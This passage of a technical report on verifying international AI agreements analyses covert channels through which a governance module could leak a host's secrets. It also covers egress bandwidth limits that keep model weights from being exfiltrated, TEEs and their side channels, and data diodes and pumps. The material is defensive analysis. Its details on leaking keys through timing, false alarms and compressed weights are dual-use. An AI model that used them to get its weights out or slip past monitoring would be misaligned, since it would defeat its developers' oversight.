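| Yes, no or silence once a day, at a fixed time | 579 bits | 162 days | 28 billion years |
| Yes or no once a day, at any second | 6,350 bits | 15 days | 2.5 billion years |
| One bit every second | 32 million bits | About 4 minutes | 500,000 years |

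The weights are safe in every row, but the key is safe only in the first row, and only if it loses its value within two decades. A well-equipped rival that had all but 50 bits of the key could find the rest by trial and error, which shortens the 256 days to 206. Changing the key may not help, because a module with enough memory can store the old key and keep sending it, and the old key still opens any encrypted copy that the rival stole while that key was in use.

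AI companies rely on the same arithmetic to protect weights from hackers. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that a developer might cap the data leaving its servers so tightly that even an attacker in full control of them could not get the weights out. But the servers also have to send text to users. Greenblatt estimated that a developer's best model might generate about as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as it has parameters, though he called this ratio his main uncertainty. At that ratio, a model with a trillion parameters would generate a trillion tokens. At roughly 17 bits each, they would total 17 trillion bits, slightly more than the weights.

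He therefore proposed compressing the text. A weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, would run both inside and outside the protected area, and the servers would send only corrections to the outer copy's predictions. In his optimistic case this takes 0.1 bits per token, so the trillion tokens would need less than 1% as many bits as the weights. He gave such a scheme about a 25% chance of fairly cheaply stopping any theft short of a physical break-in, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

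In May 2025 Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate of outgoing traffic and can block suspicious flows, according to its report *Activating ASL3 Protections*. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that an intruder would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if every other defence fails. They assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Attackers can compress the weights to get them out faster, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) lists making weights harder to compress among the possible defences.

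A cap on bandwidth can even help the inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run.

The governance module has no users to serve, so the host can cap its output far more tightly than a server's. But a low rate is not enough to protect a small secret. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a channel that keeps slowing down. The first bit takes one clock tick, the second two, the third four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate, *n*/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero and the channel's capacity is formally zero, even though it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks.

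The "small message criterion", proposed for use alongside capacity, sets out how many bits may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. A host could apply it to each secret separately. For example, whether training of a successor model has begun is a one-bit secret, which a malicious module could reveal in its first answer. If the host needs to hide that fact for six months, no module that reports during that time can meet the criterion through low capacity alone.

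The US Defense Department faced the same problem when it wrote the Orange Book, its 1985 criteria for computers that hold secrets. In it, *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a covert channel's rate as high if it exceeds 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. The guideline treats rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and recommends that systems be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second.

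A later guide from the National Computer Security Center, part of *The Rainbow Books*, concedes that no specific policy justifies the two lower figures and argues that the limit should depend on the secret. In one example, a computer processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak only about 18 of them in an hour, so the threat is negligible. Another computer generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the key expires before all of it leaks. A module that gives one answer a day runs at about 0.00001 bits per second, far below all of these limits. Even this rate is too fast, because the host's key has to stay secret for years.

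### Questions that build on each other

The module in the example answers the same question every day. If the inspector can choose new questions, even a module that works correctly can reveal a secret the host never agreed to share. Ten yes-or-no questions can identify one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 options if each question splits the remaining options in half.

Suppose the inspector knows that the host's largest training run used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations. The inspector asks whether the run exceeded 10²⁶, then asks about 10²⁵·⁵ or 10²⁶·⁵ depending on the answer, and so on. After ten questions, the inspector knows the figure to within half a per cent. Each question on its own looks like a reasonable check against a legal threshold, so the host has to judge the whole series and needs a say in who approves the questions.

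Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how much ten yes-or-no answers help a recipient that already knows a good deal. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem, asked a stronger model, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and used the answers to revise it. The answers totalled ten bits, compared with thousands for a full solution. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not, Haiku's revised attempts succeeded 23% to 72% of the time on the easier sets and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

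However, much of the improvement came from asking the questions. When Haiku answered its own questions, it solved 19% of the problems in a school mathematics set, compared with 23% when Opus answered them. On a set of very hard questions, the figures were 6.5% and 7.9%. Asking 100 questions instead of 10 brought only small and inconsistent gains. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten bits can pass on much expertise. But a rival may need much less than expertise. If its own experiments have narrowed a training setting down to a thousand candidates, ten bits are enough to identify the right one.

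Each answer in a series reveals less than one bit on average when the inspector can partly predict it. If the inspector is 80% sure of a yes, the average is 0.72 bits, by the same formula as before. A host can use this to compare proposed questions. A question that any compliant host would answer with a yes reveals little as long as the module reports the true answer, while one designed to split the possibilities evenly reveals a full bit.

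### Silence, faults and busy periods

Every difference the inspector can notice counts as a value in the formula. If the module sometimes fails to report, silence becomes a third value besides yes and no, and each day can carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A separate error message would add a fourth value and bring the total to 2 bits a day. The signature on each answer also counts, because some signature schemes have spare bits that can hold a message.

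The host does have one advantage over the module, because it knows whether it complied. A module that used its full capacity would report "no" on about half of all days, and a compliant host would notice within a week or so. A patient designer would use false alarms sparingly and put the message in the choice of days. If the module gives at most *F* false alarms in *n* reports, it can leak

log₂ [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *F*)] bits,

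where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* days out of *n*. Over a year of daily reports, a single false alarm can carry 8.5 bits, three can carry 23 and eight can carry 53. Eight false alarms would be enough to give away a secret site's location to the square metre, which takes 49 bits, and each of them could pass for an ordinary malfunction.

In some designs, a device on the network also sends the inspector a hash of each slice of traffic as a commitment, and the inspector can later pick some of the slices to check inside the host's site. The number and timing of the hashes can still show how busy the site is. If the device sends one hash per gigabyte, the inspector can count the gigabytes. It might see a large training run begin, an outage interrupt it, or user traffic fall overnight, even though the device is working as designed.

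Commitments also contain far more bits than a yes-or-no answer. One 256-bit hash per second comes to about 22 million bits a day. A malicious device that could replace a hash with arbitrary data could send out the host's key in a single commitment, so the host has to be able to recompute each commitment and block any that doesn't match.

### Schedules and budgets

A fixed schedule removes the timing term from the formula, because with only one permitted sending time, *T* = 1 and log₂ *T* = 0. The host distrusts the whole module, including its clock, so separate hardware has to hold each report until the agreed time.

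Commitments also need to be sent at a constant rate. The device can send one hash every second, hashing a block of filler when there was no traffic. This adds little overhead, because every hash is the same length. Each slice then covers an equal length of time instead of an equal amount of data, so the inspector learns nothing from counting the slices.

Where a fixed schedule is impractical, random delays can blur the timing. Moskowitz and Kang describe the "pump", a device that passes messages from a less secret computer to a more secret one. The sender needs confirmation that each message arrived, but the timing of the confirmations could leak secrets back to it. The pump therefore sends the confirmations itself, with random delays based on the recent average response time. These delays make even a short message slow to leak, but they do not close the channel completely.

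The amount that can leak also depends on the number of modules. A site with ten thousand chips might need a thousand modules, which together could leak 1,000 bits a day if each reported separately. If each module held the key, they could send all of it in one round of reports. If equipment inside the site combines their findings into a single yes or no, the limit goes back to one bit a day.

A lifetime budget caps the total number of answers the inspector receives. For example, the parties might agree to no more than 100 answers while a particular model remains secret. The budget has to cover the secret across all devices, because a new module from the same maker could continue a leak where the old one stopped. Reporting less often makes the budget last longer. A monthly answer can still cover every day of the month, so the inspector mainly learns of violations later, though a month may be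 a long time if the violation is a dangerous training run.

To deal with false alarms, the parties could limit how many unexplained failures a module may have in a year before they take it out of service and examine it. They could treat "no", silence and error messages as the same result, so that *k* stays at 2. With a limit of three failures, a module watching a compliant host can leak at most 23 bits a year instead of 365, and leaking the key would take about 11 years. The agreement could also require a long pause after each failure. The guide in *The Rainbow Books* recommends such delays for channels that work by triggering errors, because errors are rare in normal use and the delay hardly slows a system that isn't leaking.

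A log of everything the module sends would let the host enforce these budgets but would probably not reveal a leak. The same guide points out that a sender can encrypt its message first, making it impossible to read in the log and hard to tell from noise. A sequence of false alarms carrying an encrypted message would look much like random faults.

The host could go further and ask for random false alarms to mask any deliberate ones. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a similar case, a database in which any user can veto an update and one user signals secretly by vetoing. Suppose there are 13 other users and each vetoes 5% of updates at random. By their model, the secret channel's capacity falls from one bit per update to about a third of a bit, but honest users need more than two attempts on average to get an update through. In a governance module, this noise would hurt the inspector, who could learn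 even less from a "no" than they already can.

### What the inspector loses

The inspector cannot tell from a bare "no" whether the host broke the agreement or there was an error. A memory error might have corrupted a hash, the check might have mishandled an unusual but permitted workload, or the host's staff might have registered the wrong version of a model.

Suppose the host violates the agreement on one day in a thousand, the module catches every violation, and it also gives a false alarm on one compliant day in a hundred. After a "no", the probability of a violation is

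0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

Ten out of eleven "no" results would be false alarms, so the agreement would not last long if the inspector treated every one as a breach. Ignoring them all would mean missing the real breaches. The fault budget makes real breaches harder to identify, because a host that knows the parties will excuse three failures a year might use that allowance to hide a breach.

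Running the same check again is the easiest way to learn more. It outputs only one more bit and requires no new question. If faults occur independently, a second "no" raises the probability of a violation from 9% to about 91%. But many faults are not independent. A mistake in the check program (the software that turns the host's confidential data into an answer) would produce the same wrong result every time, so repeating the check would only make the inspector more confident in that result.

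Finding the cause requires more specific questions, which quickly use up the budget. Identifying which of ten thousand chips was involved reveals up to 13.3 bits, and identifying the hour of the day reveals another 4.6. Together, these 18 bits are nearly as many as a module with three permitted faults could leak in a year, and they describe the layout and timing of the host's work. The parties would benefit from agreeing on the order of such questions in advance, because a host that first hears of them after a "no" result will look guilty if it refuses to answer.

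The inspector can also look for evidence outside the module. Baker and colleagues propose staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work as largely independent ways to check compliance. These could help explain a suspicious "no" without using any of the module's budget. However, they have no fixed limit on how much they reveal, and an engineer in an interview can reveal far more than 18 bits.

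## Computing the compliance answer inside the host's site

A yes-or-no answer protects the host's secrets only if a device first computes it from the raw data. That device has to handle plaintext (unencrypted data), so the host will want to know who owns the device, where it is located and what happens to the data afterwards. The three main designs differ on each of these points.

| Design | Device that handles plaintext | Who owns or controls it | What leaves the host's site |
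|---|---|---|---|
| flexHEG | A guarantee processor beside each AI chip | The host owns it, and both parties approve its design and programs | A signed certificate, if the host chooses to show it |
| Commit now, audit later | Auditing machines in a sealed room, which receive random samples, and the network tap unless the host encrypts its traffic | The inspector trusts the tap and at least one auditing machine, and the host guards the building | A stream of hashes, and a yes or no after each audit |
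| Neutral data centre | Computers in a third country | A neutral institution, with both parties guarding the site | Hashes and encrypted copies of the data under check |

### Checking beside the chip

The flexHEG keeps the data closest to where the host uses them, because the guarantee processor runs the check program itself. Suppose the parties have agreed that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. With the methods that Petrie and Aarne describe, a check could run as follows:

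1. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read.
2. The host's software declares each step of the work, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers.
3. The guarantee processor recomputes a random part of the result and compares it with what the chip produced.
4. It adds the arithmetic in that step to a running count. When chips exchange data they also exchange counts, so each processor knows how much computing went into the data its chip holds.
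5. At the end of the run, the processor compares the total with the limit and signs a certificate that the run complied.

The host then decides whether to show the certificate. In practice it has little choice, because an inspector who expects one every day will draw conclusions if one is missing.

The host also has to check what the certificate contains. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could include the detailed log of counts, so that later checks can combine several pieces of work without counting any operation twice. They estimate that the log takes about 30 bytes per chip. That comes to 300 kilobytes, or 2.4 million bits, for the ten thousand chips in the example data centre. The inspector would learn from the log how many chips took part and how they divided the work. A careful host would keep the log on site and disclose only whether the total is within the limit.

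Automatic checking of this kind still needed a lot of research when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. They also describe a simpler version in which the processor takes snapshots of the chip's memory at random moments and stores only their hashes. The host keeps the snapshots and discloses them after an incident, or after an agreed delay long enough for the secrets in them to go out of date.

### Committing now and opening a sample later

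The same idea works for a whole data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose network taps on every data-carrying wire between a group of AI chips and the outside world. An audit then has six steps:

1. The taps hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the inspector.
2. The host stores the traffic itself.
3. Some time later, the parties pick a few of the hashes at random.
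4. The host loads the matching traffic into an auditing environment, a sealed group of computers with tightly controlled connections. The computers hash it again to confirm that the host has brought the real data.
5. They run the check program, which may repeat the original computation, and release a yes or no.
6. The parties erase the computers' memory.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. They also suggest "coin-flip" protocols wherever the parties need a random number. Each party commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum is used as the random number, so neither can steer the result. This protects the host as well as the inspector, because an inspector free to choose its samples could ask for the minutes when its spies say something interesting happened.

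If a fraction *p* of the stored slices of traffic breaks the rules and the inspector opens *k* random slices, the chance of finding at least one bad slice is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose the taps produce one hash per second, or 86,400 a day, and undeclared work appears in 1% of the slices. Opening 300 slices catches it with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, provided the check program recognises bad slices. Those 300 slices are only 0.35% of the day's traffic. If just 0.1% of the slices were bad, the inspector would need about 3,000 slices for the same confidence.

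Sampling also limits what a malicious auditing machine could steal, because the machine never receives the other 99.65% of the traffic. The number of samples needed depends on *p* and barely on the total volume. If the taps cut the traffic into tenths of a second, 300 samples give the same confidence and expose a tenth as much data, as long as each slice still holds enough to check.

All traffic passes through the taps, so this protection would fail if they read plaintext. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) describes a device that commits to encrypted traffic instead. The host encrypts its data before it reaches the device and supplies the key only inside the auditing environment. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recommend a separate key for each workload, because the auditing computers receive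 every key that the host uses in an audit.

Sampling does much less to protect secrets that recur across slices. The auditing machines need the whole model to repeat a computation, so checking a single conversation can bring all two terabytes of weights into the room, along with any confidential instructions the host adds to every conversation. Sampling protects material that differs from one slice to the next, such as individual users' conversations.

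The recomputation can run on the host's machine in an enclosure that the inspector controls, or on the inspector's machine in an enclosure that the host controls. In the first arrangement, the host has to search the enclosure for sensors that might pick up its machine's emissions. In the second, the inspector's machine handles the plaintext, but the host controls everything around it, including the wiring.

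Repeating an AI computation exactly is hard because chips add up long lists of rounded numbers, and adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. If an auditor accepts approximate matches, a dishonest host can hide some things within the tolerance, but if the tolerance is too tight, the auditor will accuse an honest host. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that two common programs for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers, can produce results that an auditor could match to the last bit without slowing the model down. To do this, the auditor needs records such as how many requests the chip handled together. These records also show how busy the service was, so they should stay in the auditing environment with the rest of the data.

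The host also has to keep data it might otherwise have deleted. Baker and colleagues note that this raises further confidentiality concerns, especially when the data come from users. If the parties draw the day's samples each night, the host can delete the rest by morning. If the agreement lets the inspector reopen old records, the host would have to guard them for years.

### A neutral data centre

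Harack and colleagues would move the auditing machines to a neutral centre in a third country. The host's own data centre still produces commitments to the work it does. The host then encrypts the data that need checking and sends them to the neutral centre. Computers there decrypt the data, confirm that they match the commitments, and run the check program with the inspector's test material. Both parties receive the result, and the neutral centre erases the data in a way that both can verify.

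A neutral state or an international institution would run the centre. Both parties would help guard it, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device on the site without asking the other. The inspector could run its secret tests outside the host's territory, and the host could keep the auditing machines away from the rest of its operations.

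With a neutral centre, the host's secrets have to leave its site. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead requires that confidential data never leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. Keeping the data there is safer, because a rival that copied the encrypted weights on their way to the neutral centre would need only the key to read them. The rival could also keep the copy until a quantum computer can break the encryption, though newer encryption methods should withstand that.

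The centre would be an attractive target, since it might hold the secrets of several states. Harack and colleagues know of no public solution to the security problems of such a building, and they regard its feasibility as a major open question for AI verification. Cutting the centre off from all networks would make theft harder, but the parties need some information to leave it so they can monitor it remotely.

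In one variant, equipment at the host's data centre would lock a newly trained model with two keys, one from each party, until the neutral centre had checked it. Harack and colleagues see the resulting pressure on the host to resolve any doubts as an advantage. But a rival could delay the release of an expensive model by disputing the result, and if the agreement collapsed, the host might never recover that copy.

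### Erasing memory after a check

Any machine that has handled plaintext may have kept some of it. To check that a computer has erased its memory, the parties can fill all of it with random numbers, which the computer cannot compress, and then ask for a random sample back. A computer that secretly reserved space for stolen data does not have room for all the numbers. The parties must know the machine's true capacity, and they must disconnect it so that it cannot fetch the answers from elsewhere. Filling the working memory of a few hundred AI chips takes tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives takes hours.

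The sampling formula applies here too. If a machine withholds 20 gigabytes of its two terabytes of memory, or 1%, then 300 random requests will reveal the gap about 95% of the time. But a 256-bit key takes up less than one part in 60 billion of that memory, so even a million requests would almost certainly miss it. Even reading back the entire memory would not rule out a hidden key, because a chip can have a few hundred bits of undocumented storage.

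This kind of erasure is therefore good evidence that a machine no longer holds the weights, but weak evidence that it has lost a secret as small as a key. To protect small secrets, the host is safer following the rule from warhead inspection that inspectors never take a used instrument home. It can keep the auditing machines on its site permanently or destroy their memory chips.

### Commercial trusted execution environments

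Harack and colleagues' neutral centre depends on trusted execution environments (TEEs), a feature of many commercial processors. A TEE is a protected area where a program can run without the computer's operator reading its data. The processor typically encrypts whatever it writes to memory outside the chip. It also hashes the program while loading it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to a secret built into the chip. A remote party can use this signed report, called an attestation, to confirm which program is running before sending it any secrets.

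Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that newer TEEs can protect software that wasn't written specially for them. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use them in AI services designed so that even the company cannot read users' requests, and Nvidia's H100 chip has a TEE for AI work. An audit could use existing kinds of chips to run the host's model and the inspector's tests on the same machine without letting either party read the other's material.

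Rival states may still refuse to rely on TEEs. A few manufacturers, such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia, certify the keys in their chips, and anyone who obtained a manufacturer's signing key could forge an attestation without the chip. A Chinese host would have to believe that the American government could never get such a key from an American company, and it seems unlikely to believe that after the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip.

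Physical access is another weakness, because an attacker can intercept signals between the processor and its memory. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the H100's protection to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. At the host's site, this mainly threatens the inspector, because the host has possession of the inspector's tests and evidence. In a neutral centre, the host's data are at risk from anyone who can reach the machines.

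Side channels are a problem in both places. Researchers have repeatedly extracted protected data by exploiting the shortcuts that processors take to save time, as in the Spectre and Foreshadow attacks. Measuring an AI chip's power draw a thousand times a second can also reveal data under some conditions, even with the TEE switched on. An attestation covers only what the processor hashed. In its audit of WhatsApp's system, the security firm Trail of Bits warned about settings that could change a program's behaviour without changing its hash.

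Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. Gloria Z thinks most of the flaws are fixable and that the biggest obstacle is hardware outsiders cannot audit. Some companies have begun to use security chips with published designs, such as OpenTitan, but outsiders can still see little of how factories make them. For now, a TEE is more useful to the host as an extra safeguard inside a sealed room than as a substitute for the room. If an attestation is false, a spying program may run, but it still has to get its findings out of the room.

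### Honest answers to the wrong question

The check program can itself leak secrets if it runs the wrong test. Harack and colleagues imagine an inspector that tests whether the host's AI model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. The correct answer, even if it is a single bit, could show the inspector how to hide vehicles from the host's army. A series of tests for particular algorithms in the host's training code could likewise reveal much about how the host builds its models.

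Vibration sensors could show that nobody has tampered with a military data centre in a shipping container, but they could also reveal its location, which the host wants to hide. A rival might set off a small earthquake and use the check program to learn exactly when the sensors registered it. A few such events would be enough to locate the container. Harack and colleagues suggest using less precise sensors and reading the program very closely.

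When the host reads a check program, it needs to look for code that does something other than its stated job, such as reporting a "no" whenever a certain bit of a key is 1. It also needs to look for a stated job that is harmful in itself, and recognising one takes knowledge of the host's secrets as well as skill with software.

The inspector, however, has good reason to keep its tests secret, because a host that knows them in advance can prepare a model to pass. Harack and colleagues recommend open infrastructure with secret test content, and they assume that the host can refuse any test after seeing its code. This right is weaker than it appears, because everything objectionable in a test may be in the secret content. In the camouflage example, the visible code might only show the model a thousand pictures and count the correct answers.

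Several partial remedies have been proposed. Reviewers from neutral states could read both sides' material. The parties could replace part of a secret test with an openly developed equivalent, and treat a sharp change in the results as a sign that the test does not measure what the inspector declared. The host could also write programs to examine the inspector's test, and reveal those programs only after the inspector has committed to the test. Each program would work well only once, because the inspector could prepare for it the next time.

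It may help more if the host commits to a model or a day's traffic before the inspector reveals the test. The host can then read the test in full but cannot adapt what it has already committed to. Petrie and Aarne add that inspectors could run improved checks on old records, so a cheater would also have to worry about tests not yet written. However, the inspector has to keep writing new tests, since a revealed one loses much of its value. The host has to store its records for longer, and every new question about them uses up more of the agreed limit on how much may leak.

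Some judgements may be too subtle for an ordinary program. Harack and colleagues would allow human assessors to examine selected data in the neutral centre and send out one bit per judgement. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments study their source code under close control. But the assessors would remember what they saw, so they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any state or major AI company. In the most extreme version, they would live for years in isolated quarters that the host had checked.

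An AI model could read the same data and be erased afterwards, and Petrie and Aarne suggest running one on site. The host would find it hard to approve the model, because it cannot tell from billions of weights what the model will look for. It could at least insist that the model give only answers from a fixed set. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system trusted by both sides could verify quite complex properties, but only if the technology develops favourably.

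### Approving programs and updates

Both parties need control over which check program runs, including after updates. Petrie and Aarne propose that the device accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. The device hashes the new software, checks each signature against its list of authorised signers, ignores duplicates, and installs the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures.

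With two parties and *k* = 2, each can veto any update. In a larger agreement, the host can keep its veto by insisting that no update is valid without its signature. It also has to prevent that requirement from being removed, because Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change who approves later ones.

One suggestion is to let a smaller majority approve changes to a program's settings within an agreed range. This is risky for the host, because checking compliance against a series of different thresholds could narrow down the size of its largest training run, so a change of threshold deserves the same scrutiny as a new program.

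The host can handle updates itself if the module only reports, because the module's certificate identifies the rules it applied and the inspector will notice if they are out of date. In designs that can also block workloads, the chips may need a regularly renewed licence that specifies a minimum software version, so a host that rejected an update would eventually lose the use of its chips.

Approval also has to cover the program that actually runs. People review source code, which a computer then translates into a file of machine instructions. Gloria Z points out that a hash of this file is of little use unless an auditor can confirm which source code the file came from. A reproducible build makes this possible, since anyone who translates the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. AI companies' systems are complex and often closed, so few are likely to meet this standard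 easily.

### Proofs that need no foreign device

With a digital zero-knowledge proof, no foreign device has to touch the plaintext at all. The host runs the agreed check on its own computers and produces a proof along with the answer. The inspector verifies the proof on a computer of its own. In formal terms, the host proves that it knows secret data *w* for which

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where *C* is the check program, *x* is the public input, including the commitments, and *y* is the answer. The proof reveals nothing about *w* beyond what follows from *x* and *y*. If the commitment covers a declared model and a stored response, for example, the host can prove that this model produced this response without showing either.

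The taps still have to produce the commitments, since otherwise the host could prove things about invented data. If the host encrypts its traffic, the taps handle only encrypted data, but the proof then also has to cover the decryption, which requires more computation.

The main obstacle is the computing time each proof takes. zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, so a host that devoted ten of its ten thousand chips to the task could prove about 1,080 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident, by the sampling formula, that no more than 0.28% of that day's requests broke the rules.

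The zkLLM measurements suggest that proof time grows roughly with the square root of a model's size. If that held for a model a hundred times larger, the host would need a hundred chips for the same assurance. If the time grew in proportion to size instead, it would need a thousand, a tenth of the data centre. Researchers have made such proofs more efficient since 2024, but Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that they slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. Occasionally proving a random sample of responses is much closer to practical than proving every response.

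The proofs also disclose more than the answer. zkLLM and similar systems hide a model's weights but make its architecture public, including the number of layers and attention heads (the parts that relate words in a text to each other). An AI company may regard these details as trade secrets. Guo, Qu, Guo and Zhang have developed proofs that hide the architecture and reveal only a model's approximate scale, but only for convolutional networks (used mainly for images), not for language models.

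Harack and colleagues question whether zero-knowledge proofs can settle most of the issues an AI agreement would raise, since the parties must first express each one as an exact computation. That computation is normally public, so the host can read every test before deciding whether to answer, but the inspector has to give up its secret tests. The host still has to recognise questions whose answers could harm it, because a proof that its model can identify a certain camouflage pattern is as useful to a rival as any other true answer.

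## One-way links and outgoing lines the host can watch

Wherever the check program runs, some data must cross the host's boundary. The inspector sends in its choice of samples, its tests and its software updates, and hashes and compliance answers come out. An ordinary network cable carries signals both ways, so a spying module could send a key back along the line that delivered a question. The host can prevent this, without trusting any software in the module, by building the line so that it can physically carry signals in only one direction.

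### How a data diode works

A data diode is a link that can physically carry signals in only one direction. In the optical version, a fibre connects a light source at the sending end to a sensor at the receiving end. The sending end has no sensor and the receiving end has no light source, so no command or software fault can send data backwards. Curt Nilsen, an engineer at Sandia, built such a link while working on ways to monitor nuclear material for arms control, and he describes it as completely one-way in Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure*.

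*An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999) describes a one-way link that Australia's defence research organisation built from commercial network equipment. Fibre transceivers usually send and receive through separate sockets, each with its own fibre. Stevens connected the two computers with a single fibre and left out the return fibre. The sending transceiver would not work unless it detected light at its receiving socket, so he fed it a steady signal from a third transceiver. Anyone can check the link's direction by confirming that the return fibre is missing, provided the transceivers are not the kind that send and receive over a single fibre.

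In *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes*, Jones and Bowersox wanted a link for publishing election results that observers, officials and losing candidates could all understand. They rejected fibre-optic devices because it is hard to tell which way the data flow without taking the device apart, and chose an old type of serial port with very simple electronics. Their objection applies even more to finished products such as BAE Systems' diode, which runs at up to 10 billion bits per second and uses electronics inside a small box to receive and retransmit the signal. A host that buys one has to open the box to check which way the data flow, or trust the manufacturer.

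The inspector's questions are short enough to send over a slow, simple link. A request to open 300 of the day's hashes, at 256 bits each, would take about ten seconds over a 9,600-bit-per-second serial port.

The diode has the longest record of use of the protections in this section. DST Group, the successor to Stevens's organisation, says that two Australian government departments use its Starlight one-way technology, which dates from 1992, and that the technology also operates in five other countries.

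### Why the direction matters

Stevens's diode carries data from a less secret network into a more secret one. The host needs the same arrangement on the line that brings in the inspector's questions, so that the module cannot send anything back along it. The diode does not filter what comes in, however. A question or an update could still activate a hidden function in the module, though that function would need another line to send secrets out.

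If the host turns the diode round, the diode protects the sender from interference but does not protect the sender's secrets. Stevens recommends this arrangement for a tightly controlled network that has to supply data to a less controlled one. Outsiders can read what the network sends, but they cannot use the link to change its records or settings. On a governance module, an outward diode would stop anyone from sending a sabotage command through the reporting line, but it would not limit what the module reports. At 10 billion bits per second, the link could deliver the host's two-terabyte model to the inspector in 27 minutes.

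A module with one diode for questions and another for answers is connected in both directions, so the host has to control the outgoing line by other means. A slow line is not enough, because at 9,600 bits per second a 256-bit key would leave in 27 milliseconds, even though the model's weights would take 53 years.

### Doing without acknowledgements

In most network protocols, the receiver confirms each message so that the sender can repeat any that are lost. A diode blocks these confirmations. Stevens's software numbers each message and announces its length in advance, so the receiving computer can list the gaps, but a person then has to tell the sender what to repeat. Nilsen's patent, *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer*, describes sending everything twice and sounding a warning on the receiving side if both copies contain errors.

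Letting confirmations back through would be more convenient, but a spy could use them to leak secrets, as Kang and Moskowitz (1993) show in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*. Incoming messages wait in a buffer until the secret computer collects them. A hidden program on that computer first lets the buffer fill, so that the sender gets a confirmation only when the program collects a message and frees a space. The program can then signal 0 by collecting a message quickly and 1 by taking twice as long. If the quickest response takes θ seconds, these two delays can carry about 0.69/θ bits per second, and a larger set of delays can carry up to 1/θ.

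Kang and Moskowitz's remedy is the NRL Pump, named after the US Naval Research Laboratory, which confirms messages itself after random delays. The delays have no upper limit, because otherwise the program could send a clear signal by waiting longer than the longest delay. Kang and Moskowitz estimate that a Pump with room for *n* messages cuts the worst-case leak to 1/*n* of its former rate. If a confirmation takes a millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10, at which a 256-bit key could still leak in about 26 seconds.

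Even this limit rests partly on judgement. A hidden program could signal by gradually shifting the average delay. The two researchers do not fully analyse that case, but write that they "feel" the limit still holds. *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010) was the first paper to model the Pump as a communication system with feedback, and it did so only for certain situations.

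In *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues (1997) call the Pump very hard to analyse and propose a "Quantized Pump" instead. It returns exactly one bit every *T* seconds, telling the sender to speed up or slow down, so the leak cannot exceed 1/*T* bits per second, whatever the hidden program does. The basic version moves data as fast as a plain buffer but may need a very large memory. Two versions that need less memory reach 90% and 45% of that speed.

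The Naval Research Laboratory built its Pump, but Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck (2005) report in *The Pump* difficulties manufacturing and certifying it. Stevens had expected a pump to be much harder to evaluate than a diode.

A governance module can avoid most of this trouble. Kang and Moskowitz point out that the timing leak cannot exist if the buffer never fills up, and an inspector sends only a few short questions. The host could store each question on its own equipment, confirm receipt at once, and then pass the question to the module through a diode. The module could not influence the confirmation, because it would not yet have received the question. To check that the question arrived, the inspector could require the module to repeat it in the signed answer. The host already knows the question, so it can check that the module added nothing to it.

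### One commitment on its way out

The Secure Gateway Device of Cankaya and colleagues is a detailed plan for the taps in their audit scheme. It sends the hashes out on a line that both parties can watch. In the basic layout, the device sits just inside the point where the data centre removes encryption, so it handles readable text. The inspector relies on the processor that computes the hashes, but the host has to assume that this processor might send out a user's message or a key instead of a hash.

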